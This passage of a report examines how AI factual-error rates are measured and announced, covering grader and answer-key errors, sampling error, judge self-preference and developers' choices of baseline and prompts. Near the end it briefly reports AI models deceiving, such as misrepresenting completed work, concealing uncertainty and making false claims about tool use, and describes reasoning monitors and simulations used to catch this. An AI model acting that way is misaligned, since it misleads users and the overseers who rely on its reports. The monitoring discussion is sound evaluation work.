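| Smoothing test, GPT-5.6 Sol | Main conclusion | The conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence | 27.4% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Claim, or reply in programming | The source or code does not exist, or the source does not support the claim | 30.2% |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, GPT-5.4 | Citation | The page does not support the facts | 52.3% |

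Some of the range comes from differences in the questions. People ask ChatGPT about many well-documented subjects, while HalluHard concentrates on specialised ones, including research papers with as few as five citations. The standard of support matters at least as much. A claim passes OpenAI's test if it is correct, wherever the evidence is, but passes a citation test only if the linked page supports it.

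Even a single set of answers can produce rates this far apart. Imagine 100 answers with ten claims each. Eight of the 1,000 claims are false, and they fall in seven answers, five of which have a major error. For 300 claims, the cited page does not contain the facts needed to support the claim. Then 0.8% of claims are false, 7% of answers contain a false claim, 5% of answers contain a major error, and 30% of claims lack support from the page they cite.

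Now suppose the developer replaces 150 of the bad citations with pages that support the claims, and changes nothing else. The developer could truthfully announce 50% fewer unsupported claims, but the answers would contain the same eight false claims.

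## Errors in the graders and the answer keys

Most published error rates for AI search come from a grader model, which can pass a false claim or flag a true one. The answer key can also be wrong, and a small sample can give a misleading rate even if every verdict is right. These problems matter most when error rates are low, because mistaken verdicts can then outnumber the real errors.

### How often graders agree with people

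OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that extracted factual claims from answers and checked them with web access. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

Disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of a few percent. OpenAI does not report how many claims people checked, how it chose them, or how many of the disagreements were missed errors rather than false alarms. People also judged only the claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal errors in statements the grader had skipped.

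Still, OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, because people often miss errors in long reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports in their own fields. The researchers knew the correct answers for 143 of the claims and had planted an error, such as a misattributed citation, in 120 of those. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

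Specialists did better as auditors. When an AI checker disputed a label, the specialist compared the checker's evidence with the existing reasons for the label and decided whether to change it. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy reached 90.9%. When the specialist was right and the checker was wrong, the specialist kept the correct label about 83% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested automatic checkers on 621 claims labelled this way. The last column is an estimate from their other figures:

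| Checker (and model) | Correct verdicts | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 80% |

A checker that accepted every claim would have scored about 60%, higher than SAFE, which reads only search snippets and rejected most of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher instead accepted most of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, may have scored higher because the specialists had revised the labels partly in response to its verdicts.

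Graders do better when they only have to decide whether sources support a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three graders with a human annotator on 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one. The graders each wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims as unsupported (5% to 9%). But the researchers had balanced the sample between claims Gemini 3 Flash had flagged and claims it had passed. If most claims in the full set passed, the sample overstates that grader's false alarm rate and understates its miss rate.

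Agreement also depends on what people see before they judge and how well they know the subject. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a grader's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria and marked 97.5% of the verdicts as reasonable. This is a weaker test than OpenAI's, because someone who accepts an explanation might have reached a different verdict without it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that a grader's assessments of research reports correlated better with near-experts' assessments than with those of specialists in the exact subject.

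### Different graders, different scores

The developers of DRACO, the test of research reports, scored the same systems with three graders. These are the results for five of the seven:

| System | Graded by GPT-5.2 | Graded by Gemini 3 Pro | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
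| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 31.9% | 46.7% | 58.7% |

Anthropic says that changing the grader shifts scores by 10 to 25 points but preserves the ranking. For each of the seven systems, the highest and lowest scores for the same reports differed by 17 to 27 points. The top four systems kept their order, as *DRACO* emphasises, but o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 changed places. The gaps between systems also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading Gemini Deep Research by 0.8 points when Gemini 3 Pro was the grader and by 8.7 points when Sonnet 4.5 was.

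The same model can give different results with different instructions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two graders based on GPT-4o on picking the more factual of two long answers. The graders differed only in their prompt and in how the software parsed their replies, yet one matched the known answers 63% of the time and the other 78%.

### How grader errors distort an improvement

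Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 claims are false, a true error rate of 5%. The grader catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 4% of the true ones. It therefore flags 400 false claims and 380 true ones, and the reported rate is 7.8%. A new model makes 200 false claims in 10,000. The grader flags 160 of those and 392 true ones, for a reported rate of 5.5%. The reported rate has fallen by 29%, while the true rate has fallen by 60%.

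If *t* is the true error rate, *c* the share of false claims that the grader catches and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = *c* × *t* + *w* × (1 − *t*)

In this example, the false alarms cause all of the distortion. A grader that caught 80% of errors and never flagged a true claim would report 4% and 1.6%, which is still a 60% fall. False alarms make the improvement look smaller because their number hardly changes as the model gets better.

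A grader that reports a very low error rate cannot have raised many false alarms, but it could have missed many errors. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the grader marked 0.8% of claims as incorrect, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of the correct claims. If it caught only half of the errors and raised no false alarms, the actual error rate would be 1.6%.

The catch rate can also change between tests. If the grader in the example later catches only 60% of false claims, it flags 300 of the first model's 500 errors and still wrongly flags 380 true claims. The reported rate drops from 7.8% to 6.8%, and the developer could announce 13% fewer errors although the model is the same. The reported rate could also drop with an unchanged grader if a new model made just as many errors but they were harder to detect.

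### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

For the first model, this gives (7.8 − 4)/(80 − 4), or 5%. For the second, the unrounded rate of 5.52% gives 1.52/76, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. To estimate *c* and *w*, the tester needs a calibration set, a sample of claims that both people and the grader have judged.

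The calibration set has to be large. Suppose people label 200 false claims and 200 true ones, and the grader errs at its usual rate on them. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate for the first model is 5%, plus or minus about 3.5 points, even with 10,000 graded claims. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from *w*, which is estimated from only eight false alarms (4% of the 200 true claims). With 1,000 true claims in the calibration set, the margin shrinks to about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first to find out which kind of claim needs more labels.

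*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates can be unstable when the calibration set is small, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor grader. Correction can even give an impossible result. With the figures above, a reported rate of 3% would be corrected to −1.3%.

The correction also goes wrong if the grader has changed since the calibration. If the catch rate has fallen to 60% but the tester still assumes 80%, the correction turns the reported 6.8% into 3.7% instead of 5%. The tester therefore needs new labels for each combination of model and grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also recommends this.

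### Wrong and outdated answer keys

An answer key lets a grader compare two short texts instead of checking the facts itself, but when the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, about the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA. A model that gets 4% of the questions wrong is then marked wrong on about 6.9%, and one that gets 2% wrong is marked wrong on about 4.9%. Halving the true error rate therefore lowers the measured rate by only 28%.

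Google researchers cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*, mainly for reasons other than errors. They kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), respected websites' restrictions on AI companies, and balanced the topics and types of answer.

The researchers then compared the key for the remaining 1,218 questions with the original sources and with answers from models that could search. They corrected some answers in the key and removed 145 questions (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. This share is probably higher than in the full set because the researchers had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are often marked wrong because the key is wrong.

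The key was also too strict about numbers. It gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, so the grader rejected 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to match exactly, while very large figures can be about 5% off. Removing the disputed questions and adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%, with no change in the model. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6%.

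They also rewrote the grader's instructions. To find unclear cases, they had the grader mark each reply ten times, and then they read the replies whose marks varied most. Under the new rules, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model cannot gain by naming every possibility.

A correct answer key can go out of date, for example when the World Bank revises a figure. A system that finds the current answer is then marked wrong, while one that repeats the old answer from memory is marked right. Outdated keys therefore tend to penalise search, which these tests are supposed to measure.

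Huang and colleagues allow their answer key to be revised. When a checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker can submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. Scores are comparable only if they are based on the same version of the key, and repeated revisions could fit the key to the tendencies of the checkers that propose them. The researchers plan to have experts review the labels again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

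### Sampling error

Even with a perfect grader and answer key, a sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate. If 1% of 1,000 independent claims are false, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. The margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the sample's error rate and *n* is the number of claims.

Claims from the same answer are usually not independent, since one misread page can cause several errors. If each answer has *m* claims and ρ is the correlation between errors within an answer, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If the 1,000 claims come from 100 answers of ten claims each, a correlation of 0.1 raises the margin from 0.6 to about 0.85 points. If all the claims in each answer were right or wrong together, the sample would give only as much information as 100 independent claims, and the margin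 would be nearly 2 points.

Comparing models requires even larger samples. Suppose a new model has an error rate of 0.5% on 1,000 independent claims, compared with 1% for the old one. The difference of 0.5 points has a margin of error of about 0.76 points, so the announced "50% fewer errors" could be due to chance. Each model would need about 2,300 claims for the same difference to exceed its margin. But more claims don't reduce grader error. With the grader that has 4% false alarms, the measured error rate for the model with a true rate of 5% would still be about 7.8% after a million claims.

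### Shared blind spots

A grader may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

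The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared errors as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked them wrong when they corrected its mistakes. A grader that can search relies less on its memory, but the same false page, such as Germain's hot dog article, can mislead both the grader and the system it is checking.

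### Self-preference

Graders may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and telling them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each transcript. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points higher on a 10-point scale when told they came from Claude. The bias is small, but the test measured only the effect of the label, and the task was not fact-checking.

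Studies disagree about how much authorship labels affect judges' scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements, which have no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared without labels, while the labels alone raised scores for "self" and lowered them for "other". But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used written medical answers, hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of the bias. The results may differ because judges can recognise their own style in written answers. If so, Anthropic's test could miss most of the self-preference that affects ordinary answers.

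*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured graders' preference for related models without relying on labels. Graders from four families of older open models chose between pairs of answers. The study compared how graders from different families treated the same family's answers, because a grader's own family may write better answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's own grader than from the other graders. Text from a grader's own family was more predictable to the grader, which may explain much of the preference. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

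Some apparent self-preference may be poor judgement. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a grader favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similar wrong answer from another model.

These studies mostly examine how graders choose between answers, which is more subjective than checking a date against a web page. They do not show how much self-preference affects factual error rates.

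### Remedies

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine graders provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that using more than five made almost no difference. Using graders from different companies can still reduce favouritism towards one company's models, but all the graders can agree on a wrong verdict.

Human checks can remove much of the distortion with a modest amount of work. In the example with 10,000 claims, if people recheck every flagged claim without mistakes, they find that the grader wrongly flagged 380 of the first model's 780 flagged claims and 392 of the second model's 552. The measured error rates fall to 4% and 1.6%, which again shows the 60% improvement. Both rates are a fifth too low because the grader missed some errors.

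To find the missed errors, people also have to check claims that the grader passed. This is slow, since only about one in 92 of the first model's passed claims is false. They still need to check a random sample of these claims, because rechecking only the flagged ones would not reveal a fall in the grader's catch rate. DeepFact's results suggest that people should see the evidence for and against each claim and have enough time to read it.

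Publishing the answers, extracted claims, evidence and verdicts would let outsiders repeat the grading, which matters when a grader is no longer available. Anthropic says this has happened to Gemini 3 Pro, the main grader in the original DRACO tests. If testers keep the old model's answers, they can run a new grader on both the old and new models' answers, instead of comparing scores from two different graders.

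## What developers report about their own models

When an AI company releases a model, it usually announces how much less often the model makes factual errors than its predecessor. The company chooses the prompts, runs both models and supplies the grader, and outsiders seldom see the questions or the answers. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5 and its successors are detailed enough to show how much the announced figure depends on the company's choices.

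### One set of answers, several reductions

In August 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A grader model with web access, whose verdicts matched people's on 75% of claims, looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. These results come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card:

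| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

OpenAI reported that, from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were false fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. Reporting only the second figure would have made the improvement look larger.

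The two rates also count different errors, since the first includes minor ones. If the claim-level rate pools the claims from all responses, 100 answers from gpt-5-thinking contained about 34 false claims, but only about five of the answers had a major error. So either most of the false claims were minor, or some answers contained several of them. OpenAI did not report the share of responses with any error, major or minor, so readers can't tell how often an answer was entirely correct.

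The last row of the table helps show whether a model improved by writing less. On the same assumption, o3 made about 1.12 false claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.34, a reduction of 70%. Correct claims fell by only 6%, so little of the improvement came from writing less. The result is less clear for gpt-5-main, which made 38% fewer false claims per response than GPT-4o but also 13% fewer correct ones.

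Shorter answers would also have lowered the share of gpt-5-main's responses with at least one error. It made 6.5 claims per response, compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. If 12.9% of claims were false and the errors were independent, that difference alone would cut the share from 66% to 59%.

### Browsing off and the choice of baseline

OpenAI also tested the models without browsing, but not on the ChatGPT prompts. It used the public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader, and the short questions in SimpleQA. The next table adds results from two more charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*:

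| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies, with browsing: false claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| FActScore biographies, no browsing: false claims | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| LongFact concepts, no browsing: false claims | 5.9% | 1.1% | 81% |
| SimpleQA, no browsing: wrong answers | 46% | 40% | 13% |

Including those on ChatGPT prompts, the results in one card therefore give reductions ranging from 13% to 85% for the same pair of models. The reduction is smallest on SimpleQA because the two models answered about the same share of questions correctly (55% and 54%). The newer model's gain there came mostly from abstaining on 5% of the questions, while o3 answered all of them.

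The reductions on biographies are large in part because OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. Without browsing, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, neither of which reasons at length before answering, had error rates of 5.6% to 6.9% on FActScore, the biography test, and 0.8% to 1.3% on LongFact. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking was only moderately better on biographies and no better on LongFact. o3 was a reasonable baseline because gpt-5-thinking was replacing it, but someone who had been using GPT-4o would have learned little from reading that the new model made "over 5 times fewer" errors than o3.

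### The same model in two system cards

Four months later, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2. It again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a grader with web access, and reported the results in charts. Aigazine gives the values for tests with browsing, and a Mashable article, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), gives those without:

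| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, browsing on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

Mashable calls the last row an "average hallucination rate" without giving the unit. It must be a response-level rate, because Mashable compares it directly with the 5.8%.

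GPT-5 Thinking is the model that the first card calls gpt-5-thinking. Its claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI does not explain the changes. It notes that it tests the latest versions of earlier models, so their scores "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but the claim-level rate fell by a factor of about four.

A more lenient grader would have lowered both rates, so leniency alone can't explain the figures. The grader may have split the answers into more claims. If 100 answers contain 750 claims and 34 are false, the error rate is 4.5%. If the grader splits the same answers into 3,000 claims and finds the same 34 errors, the rate is 1.1%, although the answers are no more accurate. The response-level rate could have risen for another reason, such as harder prompts or a broader definition of a major error. This is a guess,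 but it fits the figures better than a change in the model, which would be unlikely to cut one rate by three-quarters and raise the other by half.

Comparing figures across the two cards is misleading. The drop from GPT-5's 4.5% in the first card to GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the second suggests an 82% reduction in false claims, but the reduction within the second card is 27%. Comparing across the cards would also suggest that the share of responses with a major error was 21% higher for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5, when it was 21% lower within the second card.

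### "30% fewer" responses with errors

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) states that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. In the underlying figures, given in the appendix, the share of ChatGPT answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1% with search, but only from 12.7% to 12.0% without it, a relative drop of about 6%. The system card, published the same day, compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessors and describes it more modestly as "on par with (or slightly better)".

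With browsing on, GPT-5.1 was also an easy model to beat, because it had done worse than GPT-5. According to the card, GPT-5.2 gave 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. The card's rates for GPT-5.2 are slightly lower than the announcement's, perhaps because the settings differed. For the announcement, OpenAI used maximum reasoning effort, which many users do not.

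Neither document gives the number of prompts in its text. If OpenAI graded separate random samples for each model, it would need about 725 answers per model for the difference with search to exceed its margin of error, and about 17,000 for the difference without search. Using the same prompts for both models would probably reduce these numbers. Aigazine mentions "thousands of prompts", which would be enough for the comparison with search but perhaps not for the one without.

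The card also reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events.

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on some measures. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. When the format was flexible, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. On the closed-book AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5.2's net score was −4, compared with +2 for GPT-5.1, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. A model can get worse at declining questions it can't answer and still give fewer false answers to everyday questions, especially when it can search.

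### From typical prompts to difficult ones

OpenAI's later reports concentrate on prompts likely to cause errors. For GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without, in tests that included medicine, law and finance. On a set of conversations in which users had reported a factual error, they fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for a model released the same week, has no separate factuality test among its safety evaluations.

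Later reported reductions were larger. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on difficult user-flagged conversations. A reduction of 52.5% could mean a fall from 40% to 19%, or from 4% to 1.9%. "Fewer claims" may also refer to the number of false claims rather than their share of all claims, in which case a model that wrote answers half as long with the same error rate would make 50% fewer.

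In August 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT. The card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares their factual error rates with that of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, one contains conversations that users had flagged, and the third has difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

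OpenAI warns that these rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it chose difficult prompts to keep the tests sensitive to changes between models. This is sensible for guiding research, since when fewer than 1% of claims are wrong on typical prompts, a developer has to check many answers to detect an improvement. But a 60% reduction in errors on difficult prompts does not imply the same reduction for the average user, whose questions may be ones that both models answered correctly.

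The response-level measure also changed. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards report the share of responses with at least one *major* error, but the August card counts responses with any factual error. Its rates would not be comparable with the earlier ones even if the prompts were the same.

### How a user-flagged set can favour a new model

A test set built from an old model's errors is harder for that model than for a different, equally accurate one. Suppose an old model and another model each answer 10,000 questions and each gets 1,000 wrong, but mostly on different questions. If users flag every error and the developer reruns both models on the 1,000 questions the old model got wrong, the old model will do worse.

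Because answers vary from run to run, the old model now gets some of these questions right and might be wrong on 60% of them. The new model has trouble with only some of the same questions and might be wrong on 30%.

| Questions tested | Old model wrong | New model wrong | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10% | 10% | No change |
| The 1,000 that the old model got wrong | 60% | 30% | 50% fewer errors |
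| The 1,000 that the new model got wrong | 30% | 60% | Twice as many errors |

The developer could truthfully report that the new model made 50% fewer errors on the flagged set. If it scored the old model's original answers instead of new ones, the old model's error rate would be 100% and the reduction would be 70%. Yet users who switched to the new model would see as many errors as before, on different questions.

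OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers the first GPT-5.6 models, reports a result consistent with this effect. On its user-flagged set, OpenAI measured whether a response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only "slightly fewer" factual errors overall.

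The size of the effect in OpenAI's tests depends on which models made the flagged errors. If they all came from models older than GPT-5.5, the selection would not favour Sol over GPT-5.5 in the same way, but it would favour both over the older models. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models". It could settle the question by reporting results separately for each model whose errors users flagged, and by later adding errors that users find in Sol.

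The selection effect also can't be the only reason for the 60% reductions in August, because Sol improved by about as much on the other two sets. Those sets may favour the new model too, if OpenAI picked the prompts partly because earlier models had failed on them. The comparison had also changed. By August, OpenAI had released a new version of Sol and was now comparing it with GPT-5.5 Instant, which is built for quick replies. The July and August results can therefore both be correct.

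User-flagged sets also miss the errors that users don't notice, so a wrong dose that looks plausible may never be included. They are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known failures, but a model could pass the test and still make errors that are harder to spot.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has developed a method that comes closer to measuring how a new model will behave in ordinary use. In *deployment simulation*, it replays recent conversations with the new model before release:

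1. OpenAI samples past ChatGPT conversations at random from users who allow it to use their data. It leaves out conversations that include other media, such as images.
2. It removes the last reply and has the new model write another.
3. A grader model labels the new replies for particular kinds of bad behaviour.
4. OpenAI does the same with the old model and compares the two rates.

The last step compares two simulations because the simulation itself may distort the rates. OpenAI measures this distortion by using the old model to replay its own conversations and comparing the results with what happened in production. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as misrepresenting completed work, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so a simulated rate of 30 per 100,000 might correspond to a real rate of 20 or 45. For disallowed content, the typical factor was 1.2.

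This design avoids the selection effect of a user-flagged set because it does not select conversations for a model's failures. It also gives absolute rates, which show when a large relative change is small in absolute terms. For example, OpenAI reports that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

So far OpenAI has used the method mainly for disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, and has not published a claim-level factual error rate from it. The closest results are about honesty. OpenAI predicted from the simulation that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. It found increases in other categories but considered them low-risk, noting that fabricated facts were very rare and that the grader for them was known to be less precise.

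The method has several other limits:

- Users' questions change over time, and so does OpenAI's own software. After changing its simulation, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5.
- OpenAI tested each category for significance at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would appear significant by chance.
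- The earlier part of each conversation comes from the old model. A new model might have led the user to ask different questions.
- Replaying searches is difficult, because pages may have changed since the original conversation.

OpenAI reports the first two limits and the risk of imprecise labels, while the last two limits follow from the method's design. OpenAI first tried the method for GPT-5.4 Thinking, mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour, for which moderate errors in the estimated rates matter less.

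Before fully releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested it on a small share of live traffic, using monitors that read the model's reasoning. It found deception in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's definition of deception included fabricated facts and citations, but also false claims about using tools and answers more confident than the model's reasoning, so the drop does not show how much factual errors declined.

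### What other developers report

In November 2025 xAI announced Grok 4.1 with figures very close to OpenAI's for GPT-5. On questions sampled from xAI's user traffic, with web search on and extended reasoning off, the hallucination rate fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% for Grok 4.1. This 65% reduction equals the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. On FActScore, the rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%, a 70% reduction. The two companies have different users and used different graders and baselines, so similar figures do not mean the models are equally accurate.

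Google's claim of 55% fewer errors on FACTS Search is easier to check because outsiders can repeat part of the test. Google DeepMind published 890 of the search questions and kept 994 private. The test measures Gemini with a standard search tool, not the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Google DeepMind also announced a 35% reduction in errors on FACTS Parametric.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 report results on AA-Omniscience, which counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. These results are closed-book, so they do not show how often Claude's answers are false when it searches, or how often its users encounter errors.

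| Report | Prompts | What it shows | What readers still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Private, typical of ChatGPT | Both error rates and correct claims per response | Abstentions, number of prompts, margins of error |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (August) | Private, chosen to be difficult | Changes on three kinds of prompt | Rates in ordinary use, abstentions, answer length |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Private, from users' traffic | Rates for the old and new models | Grader accuracy, abstentions, answer length |
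| Google, FACTS Search | About half public | Accuracy with the same search tool | Abstentions, accuracy of Google's own search products |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Partly public | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | Error rates with search and on everyday questions |

These reports all measure different things, so a ranking of the companies by the size of their announced reductions would mostly reflect their choices of baseline and prompts.

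### The case for private tests

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their tests private. Only they have a large sample of what people ask their products, and public questions such as SimpleQA's represent those requests poorly. Users' conversations may include medical or legal details that are hard to anonymise, so developers cannot simply publish them. Private prompts are also less likely to leak into training data or onto the web.

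A company can protect users' privacy and still publish the number of prompts, the margins of error, the grader's instructions and how often the model abstained. For the GPT-5 tests on LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI published the exact grading prompts. A developer could also give an outside auditor access to a sample of the conversations, or write artificial prompts that resemble them and release those with the models' answers.

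Private tests can also contain mistakes that only the company can find. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration, and it noted the change in the card. An outsider without access to the answers would have had difficulty detecting the error, and anyone who had copied the old scores would have had to check the card again to learn of the correction.

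### Two claims that outsiders challenged

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had said that its legal research tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content. In an early outside test of such claims, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested the companies' products on just over 200 legal questions in 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

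LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, including ones with a false premise, so these rates are not estimates of how often lawyers encountered errors.

The claim about citations could still be literally true if every link leads to a real case, even when the cases do not support the answer. The dispute was partly about what counted as a "hallucination".

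The study's first version also drew criticism for testing Practical Law, a collection of guides for practising lawyers, instead of Westlaw's tool for researching case law. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which had a higher hallucination rate than Practical Law. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Its figures describe products from 2024, not the companies' current tools.

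The other challenge came from the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

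A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, a tester would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. A grader model could check that many, but even a few false alarms or missed errors would invalidate the result.

The settlement did not establish the true error rate. For five years, if Pieces advertises such figures, it must either explain what each one means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support its claims. These terms bind only Pieces, but they are a reasonable minimum for any company that advertises an error rate.

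### What an announcement must state

For outsiders to check a claim of "X% fewer errors", the announcement or system card needs to state:

- the exact versions of both models, with their reasoning settings and whether they could search
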